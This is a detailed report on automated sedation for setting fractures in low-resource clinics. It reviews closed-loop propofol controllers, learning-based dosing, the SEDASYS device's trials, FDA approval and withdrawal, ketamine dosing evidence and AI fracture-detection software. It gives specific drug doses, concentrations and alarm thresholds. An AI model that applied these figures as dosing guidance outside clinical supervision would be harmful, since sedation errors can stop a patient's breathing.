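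Rules of this kind need no model of the patient, but according to *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs*, they can make the reading swing back and forth around the target, react late to abrupt changes, and become erratic if interference blocks the reading. *Robotic Anesthesia* explains that the CLADS software is designed to reduce the swings by allowing for the time needed to average the brain waves and for the drug to reach its peak effect.

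### When the pull ends

Setting a fracture involves the kind of abrupt change that these rules handle badly. Pain counteracts propofol, so a controller that reacts to signs of waking will raise the dose to match the pain. That pain may continue for an hour or more during surgery, but the hardest part of setting a wrist often takes only a minute or two, and then most of the pain stops.

Suppose the patient needs a sedative concentration of 3 mg per litre to tolerate the pull, and that anything above 2 mg per litre weakens breathing when there is no pain. The pump has brought both the blood and the brain to 3 mg per litre when the bone slips into place. Even if the pump stops at that moment, the two-tank model predicts that the brain concentration will take about 3.4 minutes to fall below 2 mg per litre.

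It could easily go worse if the patient flinches during the last pull, the controller adds 30 mg, and the bone goes in a few seconds later. The blood concentration is then 5 mg per litre, but very little of the extra drug has reached the brain. With the pump off and the pain gone, the brain concentration rises to 3.6 mg per litre over the next 80 seconds and stays above 2 for nearly six minutes. If the patient stops breathing during that time, someone has to ventilate them.

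Quicker sensors would not solve this, because most of the danger comes from the drug already in the body. At the rate needed to hold 3 mg per litre, a controller that took 30 seconds to react would deliver less than 6 mg in that time.

Nobody appears to have tested a closed-loop controller on patients having fractures set, so the size of this effect is a guess, but its direction is not much in doubt. The effect fits the timing of breathing problems that Green and colleagues describe, and Absalom and Schnider note that the models cannot reasonably include changes in how strongly a procedure stimulates the patient. *Four-year review of safe and effective procedural sedation in neonates*, which covers 13,517 procedures, adds a little evidence from infants. Five babies developed weak breathing, and all five improved when staff applied a painful stimulus or lifted the jaw or chin, but the review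 doesn't separate those who needed only the stimulus from the rest.

An experienced clinician anticipates the problem. When they feel the bone start to move, they can hold back the last top-up and accept a moment of pain. A controller that receives only a brain-wave score has no warning, but the clinician could give it one, for instance by pressing a pedal before the final pull to block further doses. A machine that did both the sedating and the pulling could coordinate their timing. Numbing the wrist with local anaesthetic would be a simpler way to help, because it would reduce the pain from the start.

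Ketamine largely avoids this problem, because more of it does not deepen the trance once the patient is past the threshold.

### Time in range

Closed-loop systems are good at keeping the BIS, a brain-wave score, near its target. A meta-analysis by Felippe and colleagues, published in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in April 2026, pooled 17 trials with 1,898 patients that compared these systems with clinicians who adjusted the drug by hand. Eichhorn's (2026) *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* reports that the machines kept the BIS within 10 points of the target for 17.6% more of the time. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* puts this at about 20 extra minutes in a two-hour operation.

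Patients under machine control also spent less time too deeply anaesthetised, with a BIS below 40. Medical Dialogues reports a 17.2% reduction. The groups did not differ in time above 60, where a patient might be too lightly anaesthetised, or in the amounts of propofol and drugs to support blood pressure they received. Anaesthetists could remove the breathing tube 1.7 minutes sooner on average, a minor benefit.

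*A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System* (2016) reports an Indian trial of CLADS in 242 adults who had major surgery at six sites. CLADS controlled the propofol from the start in one group, while an anaesthetist adjusted it by hand in the other, with the same BIS target of 50. Both groups also received fentanyl and nitrous oxide for pain. CLADS kept the BIS within 10 points of the target for 81.4% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the anaesthetists.

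The anaesthetists' performance varied significantly between hospitals, but the machine's did not. Such consistency would be valuable in low-resource clinics that can't recruit specialists. However, all six trial sites had anaesthetists, so the trial doesn't show that the machine would perform as consistently without them.

*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a more ambitious Japanese system in 120 patients at five hospitals. The system controlled a sedative, an opioid and a muscle relaxant together. All three effects were within their limits for 87% of the operating time when the machine controlled the drugs and 65% when anaesthetists did. Most of that gap came from the muscle relaxant, which would not be given to a patient who has to keep breathing unaided. For sedation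 alone, the figures were 96% and 90%. Patients woke at about the same speed in both groups, and neither group had a serious adverse event.

The Japanese system's safety rules would need rethinking for a clinic, where a machine should usually give less of the drug when the patient's condition is uncertain. To prevent patients from waking during surgery, Nagata and colleagues programmed the machine never to let the propofol target fall below a minimum, and to raise the target gradually if the brain-wave signal became unreliable. One patient was outside the target range for between 20% and 30% of the operation, mostly because the anaesthesia was too deep. The minimum was apparently more than that patient needed. The patient had a breathing tube and an anaesthetist in attendance, and came to no serious harm. Under the same two rules, the machine would keep giving propofol to a sedated patient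 who was breathing unaided, even if that patient had already received too much or the brain-wave signal was unreliable.

Other trials compared closed-loop dosing with target-controlled infusion. Mahajan, Samra and Puri (2017), in *Anaesthetic depth control using closed loop anaesthesia delivery system*, randomised 40 patients with weak hearts who were having open-heart surgery. The closed-loop system kept patients near the target depth of anaesthesia for longer and used less propofol. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, also found closed-loop control better in 180 surgical patients at three Chinese centres.

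Advice alone has done less well. Absalom and Schnider describe a trial with 100 patients in which half the anaesthetists saw a continuously updated recommendation for the target concentration. The recommendation did not improve control of the depth of anaesthesia. This is one small trial, but it suggests that the machines do better because they make small corrections all day, when a person would get bored or distracted, and perhaps not because they calculate the right dose more accurately. If so, a machine that only advises, the most cautious degree of authority, might lose most of the benefit.

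### Controllers that learn

The systems above follow rules that engineers wrote. Newer ones use reinforcement learning, in which software tries many dosing decisions, usually on simulated patients, scores each by how close the patient stays to the target, and gradually favours those that score well. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* mentions an early version that controlled propofol more accurately than a conventional technique in healthy volunteers. Most of the others have never dosed a person, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists five recent systems, four of them tested only in simulation.

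A randomised trial in China may change this. Shenzhen United Scheme Technology's registration, *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, describes a comparison of an AI model with experienced anaesthetists in 164 adults. It states the hypothesis backwards, predicting that the anaesthetists will be no worse than the AI. BiotechHunter's record of the same title gives the drug as ciprofol, a newer relative of propofol, and lists a county hospital among the five sites. The trial was due to finish in October 2025, but no results seem to have appeared.

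Endoscopy is short, so it is more like setting a fracture than major surgery is. But participants must be 65 or younger, fairly healthy and not obese, and must have fasted for eight hours. People with diabetes, sleep apnoea, or heart, liver or kidney disease cannot take part. A good result would therefore provide little evidence about sedating an injured patient who has recently eaten.

Other teams train their software on hospital records. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* describes a system built entirely from existing intensive-care databases. It recommends propofol and ketamine infusion rates for older burns patients, and can withhold a recommendation and leave the decision to a clinician.

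Anaesthetists give more drug to patients who need more, so in their records higher doses can accompany patients who seem more awake. Absalom and Schnider call this the drug titration paradox. Suppose one patient is sensitive to propofol and has a BIS of 45 at 2 mg per litre, while another is resistant and has a BIS of 52 at 4 mg per litre. Both anaesthetists have dosed well, but the patient with more drug appears more awake. Schnider and his colleagues found this reversed pattern in the data from their 4,500 operations. Software that treated the pattern as cause and effect would learn that propofol makes patients more awake. Absalom and Schnider therefore argue that researchers must not use such records to work out what a dose does, and should study fixed doses instead. A simulator avoids this error only if its builders took the relationship between dose and effect from better data.

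### What a score near 50 leaves out

Felippe and colleagues conclude that closed-loop systems have a "superior safety profile" in controlling depth. This overstates the evidence for a patient with a broken wrist. A BIS of 50 indicates general anaesthesia, which is deeper than anyone would normally intend for setting a bone in a clinic. In these trials an anaesthetist kept the patient's airway open, typically with a breathing tube and a ventilator. A controller could therefore stop a patient's breathing altogether, the worst thing it could do in procedural sedation, and still get an excellent score for controlling depth.

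The score also doesn't directly measure what patients care about, such as survival and complications. *Bispectral Index-guided Anesthesia for Older Patients Having Noncardiac Surgery* (2025) reports a trial of 6,982 people aged 65 or over in 21 Chinese hospitals. Anaesthetists used the BIS to guide the dose for half of them and could not see the monitor for the rest. After a year, 10.2% of the BIS-guided group and 10.0% of the other group had died. Complication rates within 30 days were also similar, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

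This does not prove that depth is unimportant, because the two groups had almost the same anaesthetic (the BIS averaged 47 in one and 46 in the other) and so were unlikely to have different outcomes. The trial shows that anaesthetists can reach a sensible average depth without the score. A controller that holds the score steadier might still benefit patients, but none of the closed-loop trials described here was designed to show an effect on survival.

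Precise dosing may not be the main safety problem. Absalom and Schnider discuss British audits of anaesthesia given entirely into a vein, where complications often came from skipped checks and gaps in knowledge. In over half the cardiac arrests linked to this type of anaesthesia, reviewers rated the care beforehand as poor. A closed-loop system might prevent some of the failures, such as not adjusting the dose for a frail patient. It might not help with a disconnected line, because a controller that detects the patient waking may just pump faster.

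In *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann described the technology as a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit. The newer meta-analysis adds evidence that the machines control the score well, but most of that uncertainty remains for patients who have no anaesthetist.

### Measuring the effect of ketamine

A system built around BIS would not work properly with ketamine, the natural choice for the patient with the broken wrist. The score relies on the way propofol and similar drugs replace fast brain waves with slow ones as the patient loses consciousness. Ketamine acts on different receptors and tends to preserve or increase the fast waves, so a patient in a deep trance who feels nothing when the bone moves can score close to someone awake.

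A controller with a target of 50 would treat that patient as under-dosed and keep adding ketamine. This would probably lengthen the trance without stopping the patient's breathing. A mixture of ketamine and propofol, which some hospitals use, would be more dangerous. The ketamine would keep the score high, and the controller would respond with more propofol, which can stop the patient's breathing.

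The other obvious signals are also unreliable with ketamine. Nagata and colleagues used a sharp rise in blood pressure and heart rate as a sign of pain, but ketamine raises both by itself. Some sedation machines, of which SEDASYS is the best known, test whether the patient responds to a sound. NEJM Clinician describes a propofol device that does this to avoid deep sedation. A patient in a ketamine trance won't respond to a sound at any safe and useful dose, so the test would fail every time.

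Breathing is a better thing to measure. Capnography can show that the patient is in danger, though not whether the trance is deep enough, and it is very sensitive. *Non-Invasive Capnography Versus Pulse Oximetry for Early Detection of Respiratory Depression* reports 93 episodes of weak breathing among 101 sedated children, 52 of whom had at least one. If a machine had raised a full alarm for each episode, it would have interrupted about half the procedures. Staff who hear too many alarms start to ignore them, so the machine's designers would have to decide which episodes need a person to act.

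Someone can check whether the ketamine has worked by speaking to the patient, then gently moving the injured wrist to see whether they pull away. A machine could prompt the clinical officer to do this before setting the fracture, and block a second dose until the first has had time to act. This is much simpler than closed-loop control, but it may be enough for a drug that works at a threshold.

A randomised trial in Turkey gives some idea of how much patients vary. Türkücü, Parlak and colleagues (2025) gave 108 adults in an emergency department either 0.5 or 1 mg of ketamine per kilogram (*Comparison of the incidence of recovery agitation with two different doses*). For the 60 kg patient, these doses would be 30 and 60 mg. Thirty-seven of the adults were having a fracture or dislocation reduced. Doctors rated each patient on a scale from −5 (unrousable) to +4 (combative) and began the procedure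 once the patient reached −4. They gave another half-dose to anyone who had not reached −4 after five minutes.

| | 0.5 mg/kg | 1 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 54 | 54 |
| Needed another half-dose | 4 | 0 |
| Median time until alert and calm | 21.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Range for the middle half of patients | 17 to 30 minutes | 17 to 27 minutes |
| Agitated during recovery | 20.4% | 22.2% |

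Türkücü and colleagues suggest a starting dose of 0.5 mg per kilogram, which is below the adult threshold of 1 mg per kilogram or more in the guideline by Green and colleagues. Part of the explanation may be that −4 on the scale means deep sedation, which is not quite the same as a full trance. The trial also could not count outright failures, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed to reach −4 after the extra half-dose. The doctors who rated the patients knew which dose they had given. There is better evidence for a machine to use 1 mg per kilogram, which worked first time in all 54 patients, though that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

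Doubling the dose made little difference to how long the sedation lasted, but the duration varied widely between patients. In the low-dose group, a quarter of the patients were alert within 17 minutes, and another quarter took half an hour or more. One patient was combative 15 minutes after the injection, and if that patient's wrist had just been set, someone would have had to protect it. If a machine had stopped monitoring every patient after 20 minutes, about half the patients in the trial would still have been sedated or agitated.

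## SEDASYS, the sedation machine that regulators approved

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved SEDASYS, a machine that gives propofol during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, which use a flexible camera to examine the large bowel and the gullet and stomach respectively. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, built it so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could use propofol without an anaesthetist. A sedation machine for a small clinic would have much the same purpose, so the terms of this approval are a good guide to what a regulator might require of it. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the design, the main trial and the reasons for the decision.

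### How it gave the drug

SEDASYS had two units. One stayed at the patient's bedside from preparation to recovery and measured blood oxygen, blood pressure and heart rhythm. It also tested the patient's responsiveness by making a sound and vibrating a handset that the patient had to squeeze. The other stayed in the procedure room and contained the pump, a capnograph and a battery that gave staff time to end the procedure if the power failed.

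The clinician entered a starting propofol rate of no more than 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute (4.5 mg a minute for a 60 kg patient). The machine used that rate and the patient's weight to calculate a loading dose, gave it over three minutes, and then continued at the chosen rate. The clinician had to wait three minutes between increases, and the machine limited the size of each increase according to how well the patient responded to the handset.

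For a brief moment of pain, the clinician could press a button to give an extra 0.25 mg of propofol per kilogram. A 60 kg patient would receive 15 mg in about 12 seconds, and the button would then lock for 90 seconds. Propofol takes longer than 90 seconds to reach its peak in the brain, so a clinician could give another extra dose before the last one had taken full effect.

SEDASYS would not give propofol at all unless oxygen was available. As the patient's blood oxygen fell, it gave more oxygen and less drug:

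| Blood oxygen | Oxygen supply | Propofol |
|---|---|---|
| 96% or more | 2 litres a minute | Continues |
| Below 96% | 8 litres a minute | Continues |
| 92% or less (yellow alarm) | 8 litres a minute | Pauses, then restarts at a lower rate when the alarm clears |
| 88% or less | 12 litres a minute | Still paused |
| 85% or less (red alarm) | 12 litres a minute | Stops until the clinician restarts it |

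A red alarm for apnoea, a pause in breathing, also stopped the drug. Alarms for abnormal blood pressure or heart rate did not stop it, because these can have causes other than too much propofol, and the designers left the doctor to judge the cause.

SEDASYS could therefore reduce or stop the propofol dose by itself, but a clinician had to decide to give more, except when the machine restarted at a lower rate after a yellow alarm. This arrangement is sensible when the worst mistake is an overdose.

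The extra-dose button weakened this protection because it still worked during a red alarm, even if the patient had stopped breathing. The machine warned the clinician, but only the 90-second lock could block the dose. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77% of colonoscopies with SEDASYS, and it delivered 27% of the propofol. Clinicians may sometimes have good reason to override an alarm, for example if a sensor has slipped off. But a clinical officer setting a wrist would be most tempted to press the button when the patient flinched during the last pull, which is the worst time for an extra dose.

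### The trial of 1,000 patients

Ethicon first tested SEDASYS on 96 patients in the United States and Belgium, with an anaesthetist present every time. Anaesthetists operated the machine for the first 48 patients, and doctor-and-nurse teams for the other 48. The results were good enough for the main trial to go ahead without an anaesthetist in the room.

The main trial ran at eight sites from March to October 2007. Researchers randomly assigned 1,000 adults to SEDASYS or to midazolam with an opioid, given by hand. In both groups, a gastroenterologist directed the sedation and a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave it.

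The main measure was an oxygen-loss score, which combines how far, how long and how often a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. Only falls that lasted more than 15 seconds counted, and most patients scored zero. A patient whose oxygen stayed at 85%, 5 points below 90%, for 40 seconds would score 5 × 40 = 200.

| | Colonoscopy, SEDASYS | Colonoscopy, by hand | Upper endoscopy, SEDASYS | Upper endoscopy, by hand |
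|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Average oxygen-loss score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average time to recover from sedation | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

The difference in score for colonoscopy is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for upper endoscopy could be, though that group was much smaller. One colonoscopy patient sedated by hand scored 7,040, about a fifth of the total for all such patients. The FDA repeated the analysis without the extreme scores, and SEDASYS still did better in colonoscopy.

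Patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, so SEDASYS evidently did not prevent the pauses, but fewer of them led to low oxygen in the SEDASYS group. Extra oxygen may explain part of this difference. SEDASYS could raise the supply to 12 litres a minute, while the rules for the comparison group required only a minimum of 2. Extra oxygen helps because it gives staff more time to respond, although it also delays the oximeter's warning. A common type of oxygen concentrator gives only 5 litres a minute, so a clinic that relied on one could not match SEDASYS's maximum supply.

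Twelve of the 496 SEDASYS patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, as did five of the 504 (1.0%) in the comparison group. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. Some of these patients did not respond properly even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. The FDA called the episodes "non-sustained", but one SEDASYS patient spent 16 minutes in deep sedation, and one patient in the comparison group spent 22.

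No SEDASYS patient died or had a serious complication, and the only patient who needed ventilation with a bag and mask was in the comparison group. These results are encouraging, but 496 patients are too few to reveal a rare emergency.

### What the comparison left out

The two groups differed in both the drug they received and how it was given, so the trial could not separate the machine's effect from propofol's. Patients might have recovered just as quickly if a nurse had given propofol by hand. Testing this would have required a group that received propofol without the machine. Becker's ASC's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that the FDA later asked for data with anaesthesiologists in the control group. Johnson & Johnson replied that the agency had never raised this before rejecting the machine.

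Each site also chose its own doses for the comparison group. Of the 354 patients in that group who completed the study after a colonoscopy, 71 received midazolam doses of 3 or 4 mg, above the recommended single-dose maximum of 2.5 mg. SEDASYS still did better when the FDA excluded those patients. Neither staff nor patients were blinded, which matters less for the oximeter readings than for the satisfaction scores, which were very high among doctors using SEDASYS.

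Pambianco and Martin, who wrote the journal article on the study, both had financial ties to the company. The article lists Martin as an Ethicon employee, and Johnson & Johnson disclosed in its 2013 announcement that Pambianco was its paid consultant. The FDA reported that none of the eight investigators had financial interests that its rules required them to disclose, and it saw no reason to doubt the data.

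Differences between sites are a bigger problem for applying the results elsewhere. Two sites had far higher oxygen-loss scores than the rest, with or without the machine. At one of them, colonoscopy patients averaged 84.9 with SEDASYS and 378.5 without it, and that site accounted for roughly 85% of all the oxygen loss in SEDASYS colonoscopies. At the six other sites, the averages were below 3 with SEDASYS and no higher than about 40 without it.

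SEDASYS still did better when the FDA left out both sites, so its advantage did not depend on them. But patients at the worst site lost more oxygen with the machine than patients at most other sites lost without it. The cause could have been the patients, the doses, the staff or how they used the oximeters. Until somebody knows which, a good average from eight American-style endoscopy units is weak evidence of how the machine would perform in a clinic where all of these would be different.

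### Refusal and approval

In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 to recommend approval with conditions. Its members unanimously wanted one person on the team to do nothing except monitor the patient and manage the airway. They also asked for training in advanced airway management and a controlled launch with a follow-up study, and voted 6–4 for an age limit of 70. The FDA and Ethicon later replaced the age limit with one based on health.

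The FDA nevertheless refused. According to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice about the appeal, the agency sent a "not approvable" letter in February 2010 and issued a formal denial that October. It had three objections:

- Propofol's label restricts the drug to people trained in general anaesthesia. The cases of unexpectedly deep sedation did not justify letting more people give it.
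- Ethicon proposed to teach its users how to manage deep sedation, but had not tested the course in a clinical study that measured patients' outcomes.
- An extra course in airway management was not enough to make propofol safe in the hands of people without anaesthesia training, and Ethicon had not tested that course either.

Ethicon argued that most gastroenterologists lack ready access to anaesthesiologists, according to BioSpace's *Ethicon, Inc. Endo-Surgery Pleads With FDA Over Device Denial*. The company also pointed out that the panel had voted 9–1 that SEDASYS users did not need training in general anaesthesia. A developer of a machine for rural clinics would have a much stronger argument about access. But the FDA's objections were about safety, and a shortage of anaesthetists does not make a machine safer, even though it makes the machine more useful.

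Ethicon withdrew its appeal in November 2011, two weeks before a hearing, and the FDA agreed to reconsider the application, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*. The FDA approved the machine in May 2013 on the basis of the same 2007 trial. It was now satisfied because an independent society of anaesthesia experts had developed a training course, with online teaching and five simulated emergencies, and because Ethicon would sell the machine only to sites with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. The FDA defined "immediately available" as on site and able to respond to an emergency, and expected Ethicon to write the requirement into its contract with every hospital.

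### The approved limits and the broken wrist

The patient with the broken wrist would have met few of the conditions for SEDASYS:

| Condition | The patient and the clinic |
|---|---|
| An adult in good health or with only mild illness | Probably met, if the clinical officer can rule out serious disease |
| Colonoscopy or upper endoscopy | The patient needs a bone set |
| Minimal to moderate sedation | Often too light for setting a bone, unless local anaesthetic numbs the wrist |
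| Propofol and no other drug in the machine | Ketamine is the natural choice |
| No full stomach | The patient has recently eaten |
| An oxygen supply | Missing from most primary care facilities |
| A physician-led team, with one member who only manages the sedation | The officer may be alone, and pulling on the wrist |
| An anaesthesia professional on site | The nearest may be three hours away |

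A developer could remove some of these obstacles with a new trial, for example by studying people with broken wrists or testing a machine that gives ketamine. The risk from a full stomach is harder to study because aspiration is so rare that a trial would have to be enormous to measure it. The SEDASYS trial avoided the problem by requiring patients to take nothing by mouth for six hours, apart from the liquid that clears the bowel for a colonoscopy.

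The last condition matters most for a low-resource clinic, because the FDA required a person whom the clinic lacks. The agency accepted that SEDASYS might sometimes sedate a patient too deeply, and relied on that person to rescue the patient. A clinic that used the machine without meeting this condition could not claim that the FDA had found that use safe. It would be using SEDASYS in roughly the way that the FDA refused to approve in 2010, but with fewer staff and sicker patients.

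### The studies that could have lifted the restriction

The FDA required two post-approval studies and was willing to drop the requirement for an on-site anaesthesia professional if the results were good enough.

One study would have followed 866 patients to see how trained staff responded to alarms. Staff had to assess the patient urgently when blood oxygen fell to 92% or less, and give appropriate treatment when it fell to 85% or less. The FDA expected a response to every alarm, and the restriction could stay if an independent committee confirmed that staff had missed even one.

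This was a severe test. If one patient in ten set off an alarm and staff responded to 99% of the alarms, the study would still have a better than even chance of recording at least one miss. But the rule makes sense if nobody nearby can correct the mistake. An officer in a clinic would have to respond to the machine even more reliably, and might be dealing with another patient at the time.

The other study would have enrolled 7,430 patients and counted how often an anaesthesia professional had to give hands-on help because the gastroenterologist's team could not manage the patient's breathing. The FDA chose that sample size to give 99% confidence that such rescues were needed in no more than one patient per 1,000. The study would have failed after two rescues, or after one if it was caused by a gap in the training. The researchers would also have counted every patient who needed a bag and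 mask or an artificial airway, including those the team rescued without help.

The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated. The alarm study had enrolled only 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*, a copy of its official registration. So the studies did not produce the evidence that might have justified using SEDASYS without an anaesthesia professional.

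Even perfect results would have applied only to physician-led teams with an anaesthesia professional in the building. They would not have helped a low-resource clinic, even if no alarms had been missed in 51 patients. If none of 7,430 patients had needed rescue, that would have shown mainly that a well-trained doctor and nurse can manage routine endoscopy together. Sedation by a clinical officer working alone would have needed a separate study.

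### Hospital use and withdrawal

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle was the first American centre to use SEDASYS routinely. In *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*, Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017) compared 2,677 patients sedated with the machine with 2,286 who received midazolam and fentanyl. Of the SEDASYS patients, 83.3% were awake on arrival in the recovery unit, compared with 49.2% of the others. The SEDASYS patients recovered in an average of 31 minutes, and the others in 45.6. Doctors completed about 99% of the colonoscopies in both groups.

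An earlier analysis from the same hospital, which also included upper endoscopy, found that SEDASYS shortened time in the recovery room by almost 20% (Medical Xpress, 2015), compared with about a third in the later study. Either reduction would be useful to a busy hospital, but both studies again compared propofol with slower drugs, and the larger study was retrospective and not randomised. Faster recovery would also matter less in a clinic that treats one fracture a day.

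The hospital's 2,677 patients in one year were over a third of the number required for the larger safety study. A few hospitals of that size could have supplied enough patients fairly quickly, so the study's size alone does not explain why it failed.

Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it would stop marketing SEDASYS. AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reports that only a handful of facilities had adopted it, and that Johnson & Johnson had recently announced it would restructure its device business. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) gives three reasons for the slow uptake. The machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for quick upper endoscopies, and many patients and doctors wanted deeper sedation than the FDA allowed.

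All three complaints were about features that made an overdose less likely. A developer could address them by letting the machine give more propofol, give it faster and sedate patients more deeply, but that would increase the need for someone who can rescue the patient. The requirement to have an anaesthesia professional available on site probably also hurt sales, because it reduced the money a hospital could save by using the machine. None of these accounts cites injuries to patients as a reason for the withdrawal. The FDA's database now lists Scott Laboratories as the holder of the approval, but the machine does not appear to have returned to the market.

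### Faults after launch

In May 2015 Ethicon began a Class 1 recall, the FDA's most serious kind, because disinfecting methods that the instructions did not allow had damaged the plastic of the control unit. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in a database compiled by investigative journalists, gives this reason, and RecallCheck's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System, SEDPRU01* lists 14 affected units. The FDA then approved a warning in the manual against quaternary ammonium disinfectants, a common type, according to *P080009 S008*, an FDA device record republished on the website beudamed. A clinic that has to use whatever disinfectant arrives could easily make the same mistake.

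Ethicon also had to correct the software several times. In October 2015, six months after the application, the FDA approved changes to resolve "three anomalies" (beudamed, *P080009 S007*). The entry gives no details, so the anomalies could have been trivial or serious. A fix for unreliable wireless printing followed in January 2016 (beudamed, *P080009 S010*).

The changes of February 2016, described in beudamed's *P080009 S011*, were more central to how the machine worked. Ethicon adjusted how the software handled disturbances in the oximeter signal, how it warned of a poor signal, and how much time it allowed the oximeter to reset. If the software reacts to every disturbance, it will keep stopping the drug and sounding false alarms, but if it waits too long, it may miss a real fall in oxygen. A machine for setting fractures would face this problem at a critical moment, because pulling on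 a wrist shakes the patient.

The same update let clinicians switch to a manual test of responsiveness after starting with the handset. Previously, they had to choose the manual test before treatment began. In manual mode, a team member judges whether the patient is responsive and answers for them. Ethicon had included this mode for people who could not use the handset, such as those with poor hearing or severe arthritis.

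In March 2016, the month Ethicon gave up on the product, the FDA approved corrections for faults in blood-pressure measurement and for shutdowns of the bedside unit. beudamed's *P080009 S012* traces the shutdowns to the software driver for the unit's wireless connection. A feature unrelated to sedation could therefore turn off the unit that measured the patient's blood oxygen. A well-designed pump would stop when it lost those readings, but someone would still have to look after the patient until the drug wore off. In an American hospital, staff could bring another monitor and call the anaesthesia professional, but the clinical officer might have neither.

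## Deciding which fractures need setting

Every patient in the SEDASYS trial already had an appointment for an endoscopy, so the machine never had to judge whether the procedure was worth doing. A fracture-care machine would have to make that judgement before it gave any drug. It would need to answer four questions:

1. Is there a fracture?
2. Has the bone moved far enough out of line to need setting?
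3. Can this clinic treat it?
4. Does the patient need sedation?

Companies already sell software that detects fractures on X-rays, but it can be used to answer only the first of the four questions. That question is usually the easiest of them when an adult's wrist is visibly bent.

### How well software finds fractures

RBfracture, made by the Danish company Radiobotics, is typical. It draws a box around any possible fracture it detects on an X-ray. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a randomised trial of RBfracture, describes these boxes as support for a clinician's judgement, not a definitive diagnosis.

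Researchers measure such software by its sensitivity (the share of real fractures it finds) and its specificity (the share of fracture-free X-rays it correctly clears). *Convolutional neural networks in paediatric fracture detection* (Pervez, Hasan and Norrish, 2026) pooled 11 studies of children and found a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 90%. The software often matched junior clinicians but generally did worse than experienced children's specialists. Researchers checked its answers against a human reading, usually by a radiologist, so software that missed the same fracture as the radiologist was marked correct. Most of the X-rays came from single specialist children's hospitals, and none of the 17 studies in the wider review used X-rays from Africa.

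Results are weaker in tests on ordinary adult patients. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes a study of RBfracture in 1,500 consecutive patients. Sensitivity was 80 to 86% and specificity 93 to 96%. For wrists and hands, sensitivity was 91 to 94% at two of the hospitals but only 75% at the third. *Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization*, a Dutch study of 14,311 cases, reported sensitivity and specificity of 87.1%, with similar figures for wrists alone.

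Software detects some types of fracture more reliably than others. *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection* reports that software found 99 to 100% of complete fractures of the forearm and shin bones, but only 60% of one inconspicuous type of growth-plate fracture just below the knee. So software is best at finding the fractures most likely to need setting, which a clinical officer can often recognise without help. Its help would be more useful with faint cracks, but these usually need a splint and no sedation.

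Morton's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* reports that three commercial tools did well on straightforward fractures but had limited accuracy for multiple fractures and dislocations. A forearm fracture with a dislocated joint beside it usually needs a surgeon, so if the software finds the fracture but misses the dislocation, the clinic may try to treat a patient it should have referred.

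Some of the published tests are also very small. A hospital in Singapore ran RBfracture on 42 X-rays that its emergency doctors and radiologists had read differently. The software found 15 of 20 fractures and raised one false alarm among 22 X-rays without a fracture. The usual range of uncertainty (a 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method) is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

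Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of X-rays and z is 1.96. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 89% (based on 15 out of 20), and the true specificity anywhere from 78% to 99% (based on 21 out of 22). The hospital had also chosen difficult X-rays, so even a much larger sample chosen this way would not show how the software performs on everyday patients.

### Why NICE considers the risk low

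The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service, has assessed five of these tools. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) allows urgent-care staff to use four of them, including RBfracture, for two years while the companies collect more evidence. It restricts the fifth, qMSK, to research because no study had compared staff working with and without it.

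The evidence for the four tools is encouraging. In one study, emergency doctors found 61% of fractures unaided and 74% with BoneView. In another, sensitivity rose from 74% to 83% with RBfracture. None of the main studies found more false alarms with the software. But NICE's experts thought the unaided doctors had done worse than they would in real practice, perhaps because they saw the X-rays without the patient or the notes. Some studies had also used the software's own output as part of the reference standard.

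NICE rates the clinical risk as low because a healthcare professional still decides on treatment and a radiologist or specially trained radiographer usually reads the X-ray later. A low-resource clinic may have nobody to do that second reading. If the machine also decided on treatment there, neither reason would apply, and its developer could not use NICE's assessment as evidence of safety.

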